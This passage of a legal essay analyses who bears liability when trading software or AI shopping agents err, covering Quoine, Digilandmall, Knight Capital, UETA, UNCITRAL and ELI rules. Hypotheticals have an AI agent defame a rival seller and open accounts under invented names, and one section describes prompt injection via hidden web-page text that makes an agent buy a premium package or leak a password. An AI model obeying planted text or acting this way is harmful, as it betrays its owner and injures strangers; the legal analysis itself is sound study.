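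Mance's main objection to the majority's test was that it leaves out the evidence courts normally begin with, the market price at the time of the sale. If a seller accidentally quotes a price per pound instead of per piece, whether the buyer knows it is a mistake depends on the market price that day. Boonen had to judge his price in 2016, without seeing the market in which it would be used. On Mance's account, Quoine could succeed only if Boonen had foreseen this particular breakdown, or had believed that every sale at 10 BTC, in any conditions, would be a mistake. Boonen could not have foreseen the breakdown, and a programmer with any sensible reason for setting a fallback price would not believe that every sale at that price was a mistake.

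Mance considered the 6.15 email the most important document in the case and found it curious that Thorley's judgment did not mention it. Boonen had testified that when he saw the trades, he thought something incredible must have happened in the market. Mance doubted that Boonen believed this for more than a second, since B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges and could see that nothing of the kind had happened. He thought it unconscionable for B2C2 to keep the proceeds once it knew how it had got them. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them have not agreed to accept whatever a plainly malfunctioning system does.

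Quoine had been careless, but Mance did not think that should decide the matter, because most mistakes involve some carelessness. If a mouse had eaten the cable to Quoine's pricing program, he reasoned, Quoine would have been blameless and the trades just as absurd, and courts would still need a way to deal with them. He was more concerned about outsiders. He preferred to treat the contract as voidable rather than void partly because a court could then refuse to unwind the first sale if B2C2's software had resold the coins to an innocent buyer.

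### Both tests on the same night

The table keeps the Quoine facts fixed and changes one detail at a time. Only the first row records what the judges decided. The other rows are inferred from their reasoning, with varying confidence.

| What happens | Majority | Mance |
|---|---|---|
| The facts as they were | The trades stand | Quoine can undo them |
| On the afternoon of 19 April Boonen learns that Quoine's pricing program is dead, and leaves his software running to profit from it | Relief becomes possible in equity, if equity covers mistaken assumptions, which the majority left open | Quoine can undo them |
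| BTC collapses on every exchange overnight and 10 BTC for one ETH is a normal price | The trades stand | The trades stand |
| The same breakdown, but B2C2's fallback price is 0.06 BTC | The trades stand | Probably stand, because a trader could believe that price |
| The same breakdown, but B2C2's software has resold all the BTC to strangers by morning | The trades stand | A court might refuse to undo them |

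The second row matters most for someone who runs software that others wrote. Under the majority's test, a person who was innocent at the outset is not protected if they find out what the program is doing and let it carry on.

Mance's test is more persuasive on the facts of the case. It is hard to believe that anyone, B2C2 included, thought on the morning of 20 April that 3,092 BTC was a fair price for 309 ETH. Oddly, the majority's test also leaves a programmer who thinks hard about when a fallback price will apply more exposed than one who barely thinks about it. Constructive knowledge ought to correct for this, but it does so only weakly if the reasonable person must be assumed to share the programmer's reasons.

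Mance's test is easy to apply at 250 times the market price and much harder at twice the market price. He expressly left open the case of a trader who should have realised there was an error but would not have. Losing traders would have an incentive to argue about that boundary, usually after prices had moved. The majority's rule is harsher, but an exchange that wants to reverse absurd trades can plan around it by saying so in its terms. Mance replied that parties could also write clauses for misrepresentation and duress, and judges had still developed rules for people who hadn't. That is a fair reply, though it seems weaker for a company that drafted the whole contract and chose the word "irreversible" itself.

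The majority confined its reasoning to deterministic programs, and tracing a language model's output back to a programmer's decision is much harder. Thorley noticed this difficulty in 2019. He expected the law to develop further, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own", but declined to say more than his case required.

### Orders that a machine accepted by mistake

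Quoine was new because it had software on both sides. Courts have dealt with machine errors for much longer in cases with a human on one side, and those decisions are fairly consistent.

In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972), a Kansas driver whose car insurance had lapsed had an accident and then paid the premium. State Farm's computer retroactively reinstated the policy, covering the accident. The company sought a declaration that it was not liable, arguing that the computer had made an error. The US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit ruled against State Farm, writing, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." The court traced the reinstatement to errors and oversights by the company's own staff and held that it made no difference that a machine had processed the paperwork.

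In a way this anticipates the programmer's-knowledge test. The judges focused on the people who had given the machine information and instructions, and held State Farm bound because those people worked for it. The English High Court reasoned similarly in 2007, in a case about software that let brokers buy policies from insurers without either side's staff reviewing the result. By the Singapore Court of Appeal's account, the insurers had set the criteria in advance, so they were bound by policies they did not yet know existed. The judge compared the software to a ticket machine in a car park, whose owner makes an offer by leaving it ready to take money. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* in 2024, a Canadian tribunal likewise held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot, though that claim was for a civil wrong.

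The printers case shows that whoever deploys a machine is not bound by what it does when the other party knows it has made a mistake, though the cases above might suggest otherwise.

In January 2003 an employee of Digilandmall, an online shop in Singapore, mistakenly uploaded the contents of a training template to its website. A commercial laser printer priced at S$3,854 went on sale for S$66. Before anyone noticed, 784 people had ordered more than 4,000 of them, according to *Unilateral Mistake at Common Law and in Equity*, a law journal note on the case. Six friends ordered 1,606 of those, which would have cost about S$6.2 million at the correct price. They expected to pay about S$106,000.

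In *Chwee Kin Keong and others v. Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (2004), a group of friends sued an online shop in the Singapore High Court for refusing to deliver their orders, which its automated system had confirmed within minutes. The facts in the ruling were bad for the friends. They were all graduates who knew their way around the internet, and they had searched the web for the printer's real price before ordering. *Unilateral Mistake in Contract* (2004), a comment on the ruling, mentions that their messages to one another were also in evidence. The first of them had seen that the price was too good to be true and alerted the others.

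The buyers lost at trial and again in the Singapore Court of Appeal in *Chwee Kin Keong and Others v Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (2005), where the judges found that each of them had actual knowledge of the pricing mistake and that the contracts were therefore void. Under the test applied there, a court can infer knowledge from a person's experience and from what a reasonable person would have realised, and it treats somebody who deliberately avoids finding out as though they knew.

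The shop's printers were underpriced by a factor of about 58, and B2C2's ether was overpriced by a factor of about 250. The courts undid only the printer contract, although its pricing error was smaller, so the size of the error cannot have decided the cases. The outcomes differed because six people had seen the printer price and concluded that it was a mistake before they ordered, whereas nobody saw B2C2's price until morning. If Boonen had clicked "sell" himself at 11.52 pm, B2C2 would probably have lost.

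| Case | Whose machine was involved | What the other side knew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bockhorst, 1972 | The insurer's | The judges' reasoning about the computer turned on the insurer's own staff | The insurer is bound |
| Digilandmall, 2004 and 2005 | The shop's | The buyers knew the price was wrong | The shop is not bound |
| Quoine, 2019 and 2020 | Each side's trades went through software | The programmer did not know that only a mistaken trader would accept | The trades stand |

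Dana's claim over the wrong-date tickets is weak under all of these approaches. The date is a term of the contract, so she meets the requirement that Pulsar did not. But neither the seller nor whoever programmed its checkout could tell from an order for Friday that the buyer wanted Saturday. Friday orders are common, so even under Mance's approach, a reasonable ticket seller who watched the order arrive would see nothing wrong. Digilandmall would help her only if somebody on the seller's side had realised what she meant, for example because she had written to ask about Saturday, and had let the order go through anyway.

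### Knight Capital

Most automated errors never reach a judge as a dispute about mistake, because the other side clearly did not know about the error. The best-known example is Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm that traded by mistake for about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, described the incident in an October 2013 order.

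Knight's system split each customer's order into smaller orders for the market. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg sent out small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the system and did not retest Power Peg. The function would no longer stop when an order was complete, but nobody noticed because it was not in use.

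In July 2012 Knight installed new code to take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last, and Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check. When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg. Staff trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the other seven servers, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too.

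Knight's system turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering over 397 million shares. The firm ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have. It lost more than $460 million.

Nearly all the trades stood. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled only those in six stocks whose prices had moved by 30% or more from the opening price. Knight would have had almost no remedy under the law of mistake, because a pension fund that sold shares at 5% above the previous day's price had no reason to think that the buyer had lost control of its software, and Knight's own programmers had made the error.

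The SEC fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls, and its grounds did not depend on anyone's intent. A rule adopted in 2010 requires brokers with direct market access to have controls that stop erroneous orders and orders that exceed the firm's financial limits. Knight had a $2 million limit on the internal account where the unwanted shares piled up, but it had not connected the limit to anything that could halt trading. Before the market opened, its system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg and an error. Knight had not designed those messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. In the SEC's view, Knight had broken the rule before the first bad trade because the controls were already missing.

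A regulator that takes this approach can ask whether the firm had the checks that the rule required, without deciding whose knowledge to attribute to a program. This is closer to Thorley's list of Quoine's seven omissions than to his inquiry into Boonen's state of mind. The drawback is that a fine goes to the government rather than to the people who lost money.

### Cancelling trades by agreement

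An exchange rule on "clearly erroneous" trades released Knight from its trades in six stocks. Members accept the exchange's rules when they join, and so agree in advance that it may cancel certain trades. In May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The exchanges cancelled trades priced more than 60% away from the earlier price, a threshold they chose only afterwards. With the SEC's approval, they then adopted common thresholds so that traders would know beforehand which trades could be cancelled.

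Under these rules in 2012, an exchange compared the disputed price with a reference price, usually that of the last trade before the trouble began. For an error in a few stocks, the two prices had to differ by at least 10% for shares priced up to $25, 5% for those up to $50, and 3% for more expensive ones. When an event affected 20 or more stocks, the threshold was 30%, which is why Knight was held to so many of its trades. A member generally had half an hour to ask for a review.

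Such a rule does not depend on what anybody knew or intended, or on the type of software, so it works equally well for a deterministic program, a language model or a person who mistypes an order. With a 30% threshold, Quoine could have cancelled B2C2's trades the same night without a lawsuit, along with some of the other trades, such as those at 1 BTC for 1 ETH. The drawbacks are that the rule is somewhat arbitrary near the threshold and burdens traders who have already resold what they bought, though the short deadline is meant to reduce that burden.

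The rule also depends on a reference price, such as a share's last price, which a second-hand sofa or a false statement about a rival seller does not have. It requires an operator with the power to reverse both sides of the trade, and terms that everybody has accepted. In Quoine, the operator had the power but no terms that allowed it to reverse the trades, and the courts held it in breach of contract. Article 8 of UNCITRAL's 2024 model law, an optional provision on unexpected actions, is meant to give some statutory relief where the parties have agreed nothing.

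The ticket seller's no-refund clause is also an agreed rule on mistaken orders, but it leaves Dana with the whole loss from buying for the wrong night. Brokers have some influence over an exchange's rules and rely on them as both buyers and sellers, so they have reason to want rules that are fair to whoever makes a mistake. The ticket seller writes its terms alone and rarely places a mistaken order itself.

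## Where the transaction rules fail for language-model agents

In the Quoine case, the judges could trace a strange price to the man who had typed it into his software. UETA's drafters relied on a similar link when they treated an automated order as the product of somebody's programming. The link between what a person enters and what the software does is much weaker with a language-model agent. This does little harm when the agent buys roughly what its owner wanted, but the transaction rules work less well the further the agent departs from that, and they do not cover a false post or a break-in.

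### Whose knowledge counts when nobody chose the price

In the law of mistake, knowledge matters most when one side gains from the other's error. Suppose a seller lists four Saturday seats at $5.80 instead of $580. Dana's agent, acting on one sentence of instructions, buys them while she is asleep. To cancel the next morning, the seller usually has to show that the buyer knew, or should have known, that the price was a mistake.

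The majority in Quoine looked at what the programmer knew up to the time of the contract. Dana did not know the listing existed, and the developer, who built an agent that can shop for almost anything, did not know about the concert. If a court applies the test literally, it will find that nobody knew about the mistake, and the seller will have to hand over the seats for $5.80. Had Dana seen the listing herself, she would probably have lost, like the six friends who ordered the S$66 printers, so the literal test gives bargain hunters a reason to use agents.

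A court could look at the owner's instructions instead. If Dana had written "find pricing mistakes and buy before the shop notices", she would have had the purpose the majority was looking for, and the test would work as well as it does for a hand-written program. It would also work if the agent told her that a price looked wrong and she let it continue, because knowledge gained before the contract counts. But most instructions describe what the owner wants without mentioning the seller's errors. A test limited to this evidence would favour owners who write very little, and the owner in the matplotlib case rarely wrote more than ten words at a time.

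The developer's knowledge is a worse substitute. Thorley turned to the programmer for an explanation of the price, but the developer of a language model usually cannot explain a single purchase. It may know that its agents sometimes buy at mistaken prices, much as a car maker knows that some of its cars will speed. If this general knowledge counted as knowledge of each purchase, a seller could cancel almost any underpriced sale to an agent, even at a believable price. That rule would also be hard on Dana, who has no access to what the company knows.

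The remaining evidence is the agent's own log. Many agents write out their reasoning, and the log of this purchase might contain the line "Price is almost certainly an error, buy before they fix it." The printer buyers' messages to one another were similar evidence. The Future of Privacy Forum describes action logs as a way for companies to show users why an agent bought something and to prove that the user had authorised it. A seller could use the same log to prove that the error was obvious.

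The log is imperfect evidence because the same model generates it, and it may not record what actually led to the purchase. The seller must also obtain it. UNCITRAL mentions operation logs among the information that parties might disclose, but it decided against imposing a duty to disclose and notes that a third-party provider's information may be protected.

UETA and the model law treat software as a tool with no will of its own. A court that found that the tool "knew" about the price would instead be treating it as an employee, whose knowledge usually counts as the employer's. Section 15(e) of UETA suggests a way to avoid this conflict. Under that section a message can arrive even though no individual is aware of it, and the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws compares this to a person who never reads a notice that came by post. Receiving a message is not the same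 as knowing what is in it. Still, a warning in Dana's inbox that the price looks wrong arguably gives her reason to know of the error. A line in a long technical log that she has never opened is a much weaker basis for saying so.

German lawyers have a simpler answer to part of the problem. Kern reports in *From Code to Consent* that the prevailing opinion in Germany treats the AI as the user's tool and infers a general intention to act and make contracts from the user's decision to use it. That intention covers any declaration by the system that the other side could take for a binding declaration by the user. This answers Dana if she objects that she never meant to buy those particular seats, but it does not help the seller who listed them at $5.80, because a general intention to buy tickets includes no belief about whether a price is a misprint.

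Lord Mance's dissent in Quoine probably offers the best substitute. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the price. A court can ask the same about seats sold at a hundredth of their normal price without tracing the purchase to anyone, and it can use the agent's log as evidence that the error was plain from the listing. This would not contradict the majority, who confined their reasoning to deterministic programs.

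### Errors by the buyer's own machine

Dana's wrong-date tickets raise the opposite problem, because the error is on her side. UETA has a rule for errors, in section 10(2). It is for somebody who types 1,000 into a shop's website when they meant 100. An individual can undo such an order if:

- the error was the individual's own, made in dealing with another person's electronic agent;
- that electronic agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it;
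- on learning of the error, the individual promptly tells the other side and takes reasonable steps to return what they received, without having used it or benefited from it.

A shop cannot exclude this right in its terms. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws explains that a person who makes a mistake while dealing with a machine may have no chance to correct it before the goods ship, and that the rule gives the machine's operator a reason to add a confirmation page.

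A personal agent acts for the consumer. When Dana's agent mistakenly picks Friday, Dana has made no error. The drafters call a mistake by an electronic agent a "system error" and leave it to the ordinary law of mistake, unless the parties had agreed on a procedure for catching errors.

Section 10(2) can even work against Dana. Suppose her agent negotiates with Omar for his spare ticket, and he types $15 when he means $150. Because Omar is an individual who made an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, he can undo the sale if the agent gave him no chance to correct the figure.

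Some lawyers read section 10 more generously. In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Stern and Greenwood interpret it as letting customers reverse mistaken purchases by their own shopping agent if the agent gave them no way to prevent or correct the error. They therefore advise agent companies to build in a review step. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the section in much the same way. Proskauer says only that it may be relevant to misread prompts.

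The generous reading has some support in the text, but it conflicts with the rule's other requirements and directly with the drafters' comment. The developer is "another person", so Dana is arguably dealing with the developer's electronic agent when she types her instructions. But the error must be her own, and the agent made this one. She would also have to notify the person who received the order and return the tickets to them, and that person is the ticket seller. The seller would then have to refund her because a developer it had never dealt with left out a confirmation screen. This would give the seller no incentive to prevent errors, since it doesn't control the screen.

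Section 10(2) might not help Dana even if a court applied it to agents. Online checkouts commonly show an order summary, including the date, before the final button. A human buyer might notice "Friday" there, but Dana's agent clicked through it, and the seller can argue that the summary was the opportunity for correction that the section requires.

Section 10(2) does fit one kind of shopping agent, the assistant a seller runs on its own website. If Dana makes a mistake while talking to the ticket seller's assistant, the section covers it because she is dealing with the seller's machine.

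So her case depends on the ordinary law of mistake. Stern and Greenwood take the American conditions from the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of the case law. The mistake must concern a basic assumption on which the person made the contract, and it must materially disadvantage them. They must not bear the risk of it. Either the other side must have known or had reason to know of the mistake, or the result must be so one-sided that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

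Dana meets the first two conditions, since tickets for the wrong night are useless to her. Stern and Greenwood leave open whether agents' errors are so well known that customers accept the risk by using an agent. An owner who has chosen to let the agent pay without asking seems to have accepted much of that risk. Dana fails the last condition in any case, because the seller had no reason to suspect that an order for Friday was a mistake, and $580 for four real seats at the normal price is not unconscionable.

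Article 8 of UNCITRAL's 2024 model law is the only provision in these texts designed for unexpected acts by software. UNCITRAL starts from the principle that whoever uses an automated system bears the risk of its output. Under article 8, the other party cannot rely on the output if two conditions hold:

1. The user could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it.

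Dana has a fair argument on the first condition. Everyone knows that agents make mistakes, but under the guide, courts look at the particular action in its circumstances, and few people who ask for Saturday expect to get Friday. Her case also fits the delegates' description, during the drafting, of an unexpected action as one where the user, had they known, would not have made the contract or would have wanted fundamentally different terms.

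Dana fails the second condition because the seller saw only a normal order. For small errors, meeting one condition makes the other harder to meet. If agents often book the wrong night, sellers have more reason to be suspicious, but owners have more reason to expect the error. If agents rarely do, Dana's surprise is reasonable, but so is the seller's lack of suspicion. Both conditions are clearly met only when an order is grossly out of line, such as one for 400 seats.

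Article 8 is also optional for legislatures, and it applies "unless otherwise agreed", so a ticket seller could probably exclude it with one line in its terms, subject to consumer law. The seller can't exclude section 10(2) of UETA, but that section doesn't cover Dana's problem.

### What the seller could see

If Dana had sent a friend to the box office with her card and he had bought Friday tickets by mistake, a court would apply the law of agency. The friend would have had no actual authority to buy for Friday. But a principal is also bound by apparent authority, which exists when the principal's conduct leads the other side to reasonably believe that the agent may act on the principal's behalf. The agent's own assurances are not enough. By giving her friend the card, Dana would have made him appear authorized to buy her tickets for any night, so she would have to pay.

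An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot be an agent in this sense, and apparent authority applies to it only by analogy. For an ordinary order, the analogy gives the same result as the tool theory, because Dana connected her account and card and the seller reasonably relied on them. The results differ when the seller knows about a limit. Under agency law, a seller cannot rely on authority that it knows the agent lacks. Under the tool theory, the order is Dana's act regardless, and the seller's knowledge matters only afterwards, under the law of mistake or article 8.

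Until recently, merchants had no convenient way to learn such limits. The Future of Privacy Forum describes protocols that let an agent tell a merchant what its user has authorised it to do. Dana's order might arrive with a machine-readable note, "four tickets, Saturday, at most $600", and an order for Friday would contradict that note.

The table gives the probable result for the wrong-date tickets, inferred from the rules above and assuming the seller's terms do not change it.

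| What reaches the seller | Law of mistake | Apparent authority, by analogy | Article 8, where enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary order for Friday | Dana keeps the tickets | Dana is bound | No relief |
| The same order, marked as coming from an AI agent | Dana keeps the tickets | Dana is bound | No relief, unless something else about the order is odd |
| The order, after a message from Dana asking for Saturday seats | Relief is possible | Doubtful | Relief is possible |
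| The order, with a note limiting the agent to Saturday | Relief is likely | Dana is not bound | Relief is likely |

In the second row, the seller knows it is dealing with an agent and that some such orders are wrong, but it can't tell which. That knowledge therefore helps Dana very little unless the seller also knows what she asked for. Stern and Greenwood use a similar example, in which an agent books a hotel in Paris, France, for a customer who needs to be in Paris, Texas. They ask whether the hotel should have realised the mistake if the reservation included a note that the guest was coming for a conference in Texas.

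In the last row, perhaps no human at the seller reads the note. This again raises the question of whose knowledge counts, but the question is easier here because a seller that sets up its system to receive such notes has reason to know what they contain. A seller could avoid the problem by refusing the notes, but it would then lose evidence that helps prove the agent was acting for Dana if she later denies it.

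Because the order was ordinary and carried no note, Dana has bought four tickets for Friday and owes the $580. If the seller's terms allow no refund, her remaining options are to resell the tickets or seek compensation from the developer.

### Draft rules from the European Law Institute

The European Law Institute, which drafts model rules for legislators and contract writers, has proposed two ways to change this position, one of which is by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers terms that two companies, or a platform and its business users, could adopt in advance. It is a working draft of May 2026 that the Institute has not approved, and it does not cover consumers, so it would not apply to Dana.

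The terms are still useful for seeing how much depends on the definition of an "unexpected outcome", for which the drafters give three options. Suppose Dana were an events company and had agreed to these terms with the seller:

- Under option A, an action is unexpected if it falls outside the purposes or parameters set in the contract between the parties. If the contract lets agents buy any ticket on sale, the Friday order is within it, and the company must pay.
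- Under option B, it is unexpected if the parties could not reasonably have expected it, given the kind of system and its permitted uses. The outcome is uncertain, because both sides know that language models make such errors.
- Under option C, it is unexpected if it departs from the parameters or objectives that the user set. The company set "Saturday", so it has a good case.

The drafters offer separate options for what happens after an unexpected outcome. Under the simplest, the user does not bear its legal effects. Under another, the user can only object and invite the other side to drop the deal. A third lets the user accept or reject the unexpected action, with prompt notice. That choice could be valuable to a company whose agent had bought for the wrong night, since it could check Friday's resale prices before deciding. Sellers would have good reason to resist this option, especially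 if it were combined with option C, under which the seller cannot see the settings that determine whether the sale stands.

The Institute's other project, a set of model rules for "digital assistants" adopted in 2025, would protect consumers better. According to the European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), article 22 limits when an assistant's actions are attributed to the consumer if the assistant departs from reasonable expectations. Under article 6, suppliers must build in either a confirmation step or a chance to object, or let the consumer opt out altogether. Dana could rely on article 22 if a country enacted it, and a confirmation step might have caught the wrong date before she had to.

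At the same event, Sophia Tang of Wuhan University questioned whether this was fair to traders when an assistant behaves unpredictably. The objection is a good one in the case of the Friday tickets. Article 8 protects a seller who had no reason for suspicion, whereas a rule based on the consumer's reasonable expectations shifts the loss to a seller who did nothing wrong. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, feared that some of the provisions were too rigid and could hold back innovation. A confirmation step is less convenient for the owner, but it avoids the dispute.

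### When an outsider steers the agent

In the examples so far, the agent made its own mistakes. In a prompt injection, someone plants text where an agent will read it, to make the agent follow their instructions instead of its owner's. For example, a web page might contain a line, invisible to human readers, telling any AI shopper that its user has already approved the premium package. Dana's agent reads the page and buys the package.

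UETA's drafters were thinking about impostors. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws explains that a supposed buyer can respond to evidence that an order is theirs by offering evidence of forgery. A seller's security procedure, which can be as simple as a phone call, helps to rebut that claim. It creates no legal presumption that the order is genuine, and its strength affects only how much weight the evidence carries.

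All of that evidence is about who sent the order. After a prompt injection the account, the card and the agent are all Dana's, and the security checks succeed because there is no impostor to detect. The difference produces some odd results:

| What the outsider does | Who places the order | Likely position under UETA |
|---|---|---|
| Puts Dana's name on an order from their own computer | The outsider | Not Dana's act |
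| Steals her password and orders through her account | The outsider | Not Dana's act, though she may struggle to prove it |
| Plants text that makes her agent reveal the password, then places the order | The outsider | Not Dana's act, with the same difficulty of proof |
| Plants text that makes her agent place the order | Dana's agent | Probably Dana's act |

The last two rows involve the same person, the same trick and the same loss, but Dana is probably bound only in the last row.

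The nearest human parallel is a clerk whom a swindler talks into ordering goods. The clerk did place the order, so the employer usually has to honour it if the supplier was honest. If the supplier was the swindler, or knew about the swindle, the employer can undo the contract for fraud. The same distinction would work tolerably well for Dana. She can escape the contract if she can find the seller and prove that the seller planted the text. If the seller is honest, she has to pay, because article 8 and the law of mistake both depend on what the seller knew or should have known.

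One can argue instead that the purchase is the outsider's act, because a hijacked agent is more like a stolen car than a gullible clerk. Under article 7(2) of the UNCITRAL model law, an action belongs to the person who "uses the system for that purpose". Dana deployed the agent, but the outsider may have controlled the action and taken the benefit, both of which count under the guide. However, the guide lists third-party interference among the situations that article 8 covers, and article 8 applies only to an action that already belongs to a party to the contract. The drafters therefore seem to have expected users to answer for at least some actions that outsiders had distorted.

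A workable test would be whether the agent was still doing the owner's errand. If planted text made it buy premium tickets instead of standard ones, it was still shopping for Dana, and the order is hers. If the text made it buy gift cards and email the codes to a stranger, it was serving the stranger's purpose, not Dana's. Cases in between will be hard, and someone will need logs to show what the agent had read.

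Attributing the act to the outsider usually moves the loss to an honest seller who had no way to detect the planted text. Sellers can protect themselves by asking the owner to approve large orders through a channel that the agent cannot reach, such as a phone call. Whether Dana's bank has to refund the payment is a separate matter, because UETA excludes cheques and electronic funds transfers, and other laws limit some payers' losses.

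### Acts that are not transactions

UETA applies only to electronic records and signatures that relate to a transaction. Section 2(16) defines a transaction as an action or set of actions between two or more persons in business, commercial or governmental affairs. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws explains that the term excludes "unilateral or non-transactional actions". Its examples include a will or a health-care power of attorney that a person makes alone, but the same words exclude most of the harmful things an agent can do to a stranger.

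UETA applies only to transactions between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, and its drafters had in mind two willing parties. When Dana's agent posted a false claim that a rival ticket seller is a fraud, the rival had no dealings with Dana and had agreed to nothing. The same is true of a company whose network an agent breaks into, and it was true of Shambaugh when an agent published its post about him.

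A lawyer could argue that the Act covers the post, because UETA applies to records related to a transaction, including a company's internal accounts of it, and the agent was trying to buy tickets when it wrote the post. The argument is strained, and winning it would help the rival little. Section 9(a) would make the post Dana's act, but under section 9(b) its legal effect would still depend on other law, in this case defamation.

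The international and federal texts are also limited to transactions. The attribution rule in the UNCITRAL model law applies only to the use of automated systems to form or perform contracts. The electronic-agent provision in E-SIGN covers contracts and other records relating to a transaction.

Dana's second act, opening accounts in invented names, is partly a transaction, because the agent has to accept the platform's terms to open an account. The acceptance is probably Dana's act despite the false name, so the platform can claim that she broke its limit of two tickets per customer. Whether she has also committed an offence depends on a different statute with its own conditions, and UETA does not help a prosecutor prove them.

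This gap is the most serious one for unlawful acts because it leaves out the people with the least protection. A merchant can protect itself through its terms and often risks little more than the price. The rival seller has no such protection, and a false accusation of fraud may do it far more harm than losing the price of four tickets.

The electronic-transaction statutes do not settle whether it matters that an owner did not choose the false sentence her agent wrote. The best reply is that they never needed to cover such acts, because UETA's drafters said that section 9 left existing rules of attribution alone, and those rules already reach people who do harm through machines. If Dana had written a program to publish a particular false sentence, a court would need no statute to conclude that she had published it. But existing law answers that case easily because she chose the sentence,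 which she did not do when her agent wrote one.

A court might borrow the contract rule to fill the gap. The UETA comment about tools is broadly worded, and UNCITRAL suggests that the model law's concepts may offer guidance on obligations outside contract. But the contract rule exists largely to protect a seller who relies on an order and ships the goods. The rival did not rely on anything Dana's agent did. She says the agent injured her, and whether Dana must pay for an injury often depends on whether Dana was careless. The rule that an owner's surprise is not enough by itself to defeat attribution is tolerable when the owner faces a bill for tickets, but much less so when the owner could face a criminal conviction.

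English lawyers have also separated contract formation from other civil liability. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* summarises a statement on AI and civil liability by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes views on how English law applies to new technology. The statement covers negligence, vicarious liability, product liability and defamation, among other grounds, but expressly excludes contract formation by AI. Under either approach, a lawyer advising Dana would need one body of law for the tickets and another for the post, although both resulted from the same instruction.

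## Civil wrongs against strangers

The rival ticket seller has no contract with Dana, so the law on electronic orders does not help. To recover for the false accusation of fraud, the seller must sue in tort, the law of civil wrongs, and show that Dana is liable for the agent's post. The seller could argue that she committed the wrong herself, using the agent as an instrument, or that she was careless in choosing, instructing or supervising it. The seller could also argue that she is liable for the agent's acts as an employer is for an employee's, or that she is liable however careful she was, as the keeper of a tiger is. A claimant can plead all of these at once and needs only one to succeed.

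### Dana as the publisher

Had Dana told her agent to post that the rival is a fraud, she would clearly have published the accusation herself, but she asked only for tickets. Calling the agent her instrument may make the post her act, but most civil wrongs also have a mental element, which varies a good deal:

- Deceit requires a person who knows that a statement is false, or doesn't care. Dana did not know that the statement existed.
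- Wrongs against property require less. Someone who takes a stranger's umbrella by mistake and then loses it has to pay for it. But they did mean to take that umbrella, whereas Dana did not mean to do anything to the seller.
- Copyright infringement in the United States requires no bad intent, but it does require a human act of copying. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, imagine a user who asks an AI for a report on market trends, whereupon it sends out other agents that copy protected material wholesale. They think the request is too general, and too remote from the copying, to make the user directly liable.

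The rules on defamation, the publication of a false statement that damages someone's reputation, vary by country. Under the traditional English rule, a publisher who took every care to check a story was still liable if it was false and no other defence applied. In the United States, a private claimant generally has to show that the publisher was at least careless about the truth. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. American law also counts a statement as published only if the defendant communicated it intentionally or through a negligent act. The ticket seller is probably a private claimant, so the claim against Dana depends on whether she was careless.

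Dana's position changes once she learns about the post. In *Hellar v. Bianco*, a 1952 California case, someone wrote a sexual slur about a woman, with her phone number, on a tavern's toilet wall. Her husband phoned the bartender to demand its removal, but it was still there that evening. The appeal court held that a jury could find that the tavern's owners had republished the words by leaving them up. Dana has similar control over her account. If she ignores the seller's complaint, the seller no longer needs to prove anything about how the agent works.

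Dana might invoke section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which the security technologist Bruce Schneier quotes in *AI and Liability* (2026). Under it, no "provider or user" of an interactive computer service counts as the publisher of information from "another information content provider". Dana is a user, and she could argue that the words came from the developer's model. The argument looks weak, because the statute defines a content provider to include anyone even partly responsible for creating the information, and Dana set the agent to work.

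In California, Dana also cannot defend herself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Section 1714.46 of the Civil Code bars that defense to a civil claim for any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the section is narrow. Dana can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that something else caused it. The section also creates no strict liability, so the seller must still prove the rest of the claim.

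### Why Air Canada was an easier defendant

*Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) comes up in most discussions of AI liability. The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims online, heard a claim about an answer from the chatbot on the airline's website. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after the ticket was issued, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications made after travel. Moffatt flew and then applied, and the airline refused.

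The tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information that someone reasonably relies on to their detriment. The airline owed its customer a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", and rejected that defence.

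Schneier concludes that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them and that the law should treat them that way. This is hard to dispute when a company uses machines to answer the public. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, which the court regarded as an expression of the company's own business. It rejected Google's argument that readers could have checked the answer.

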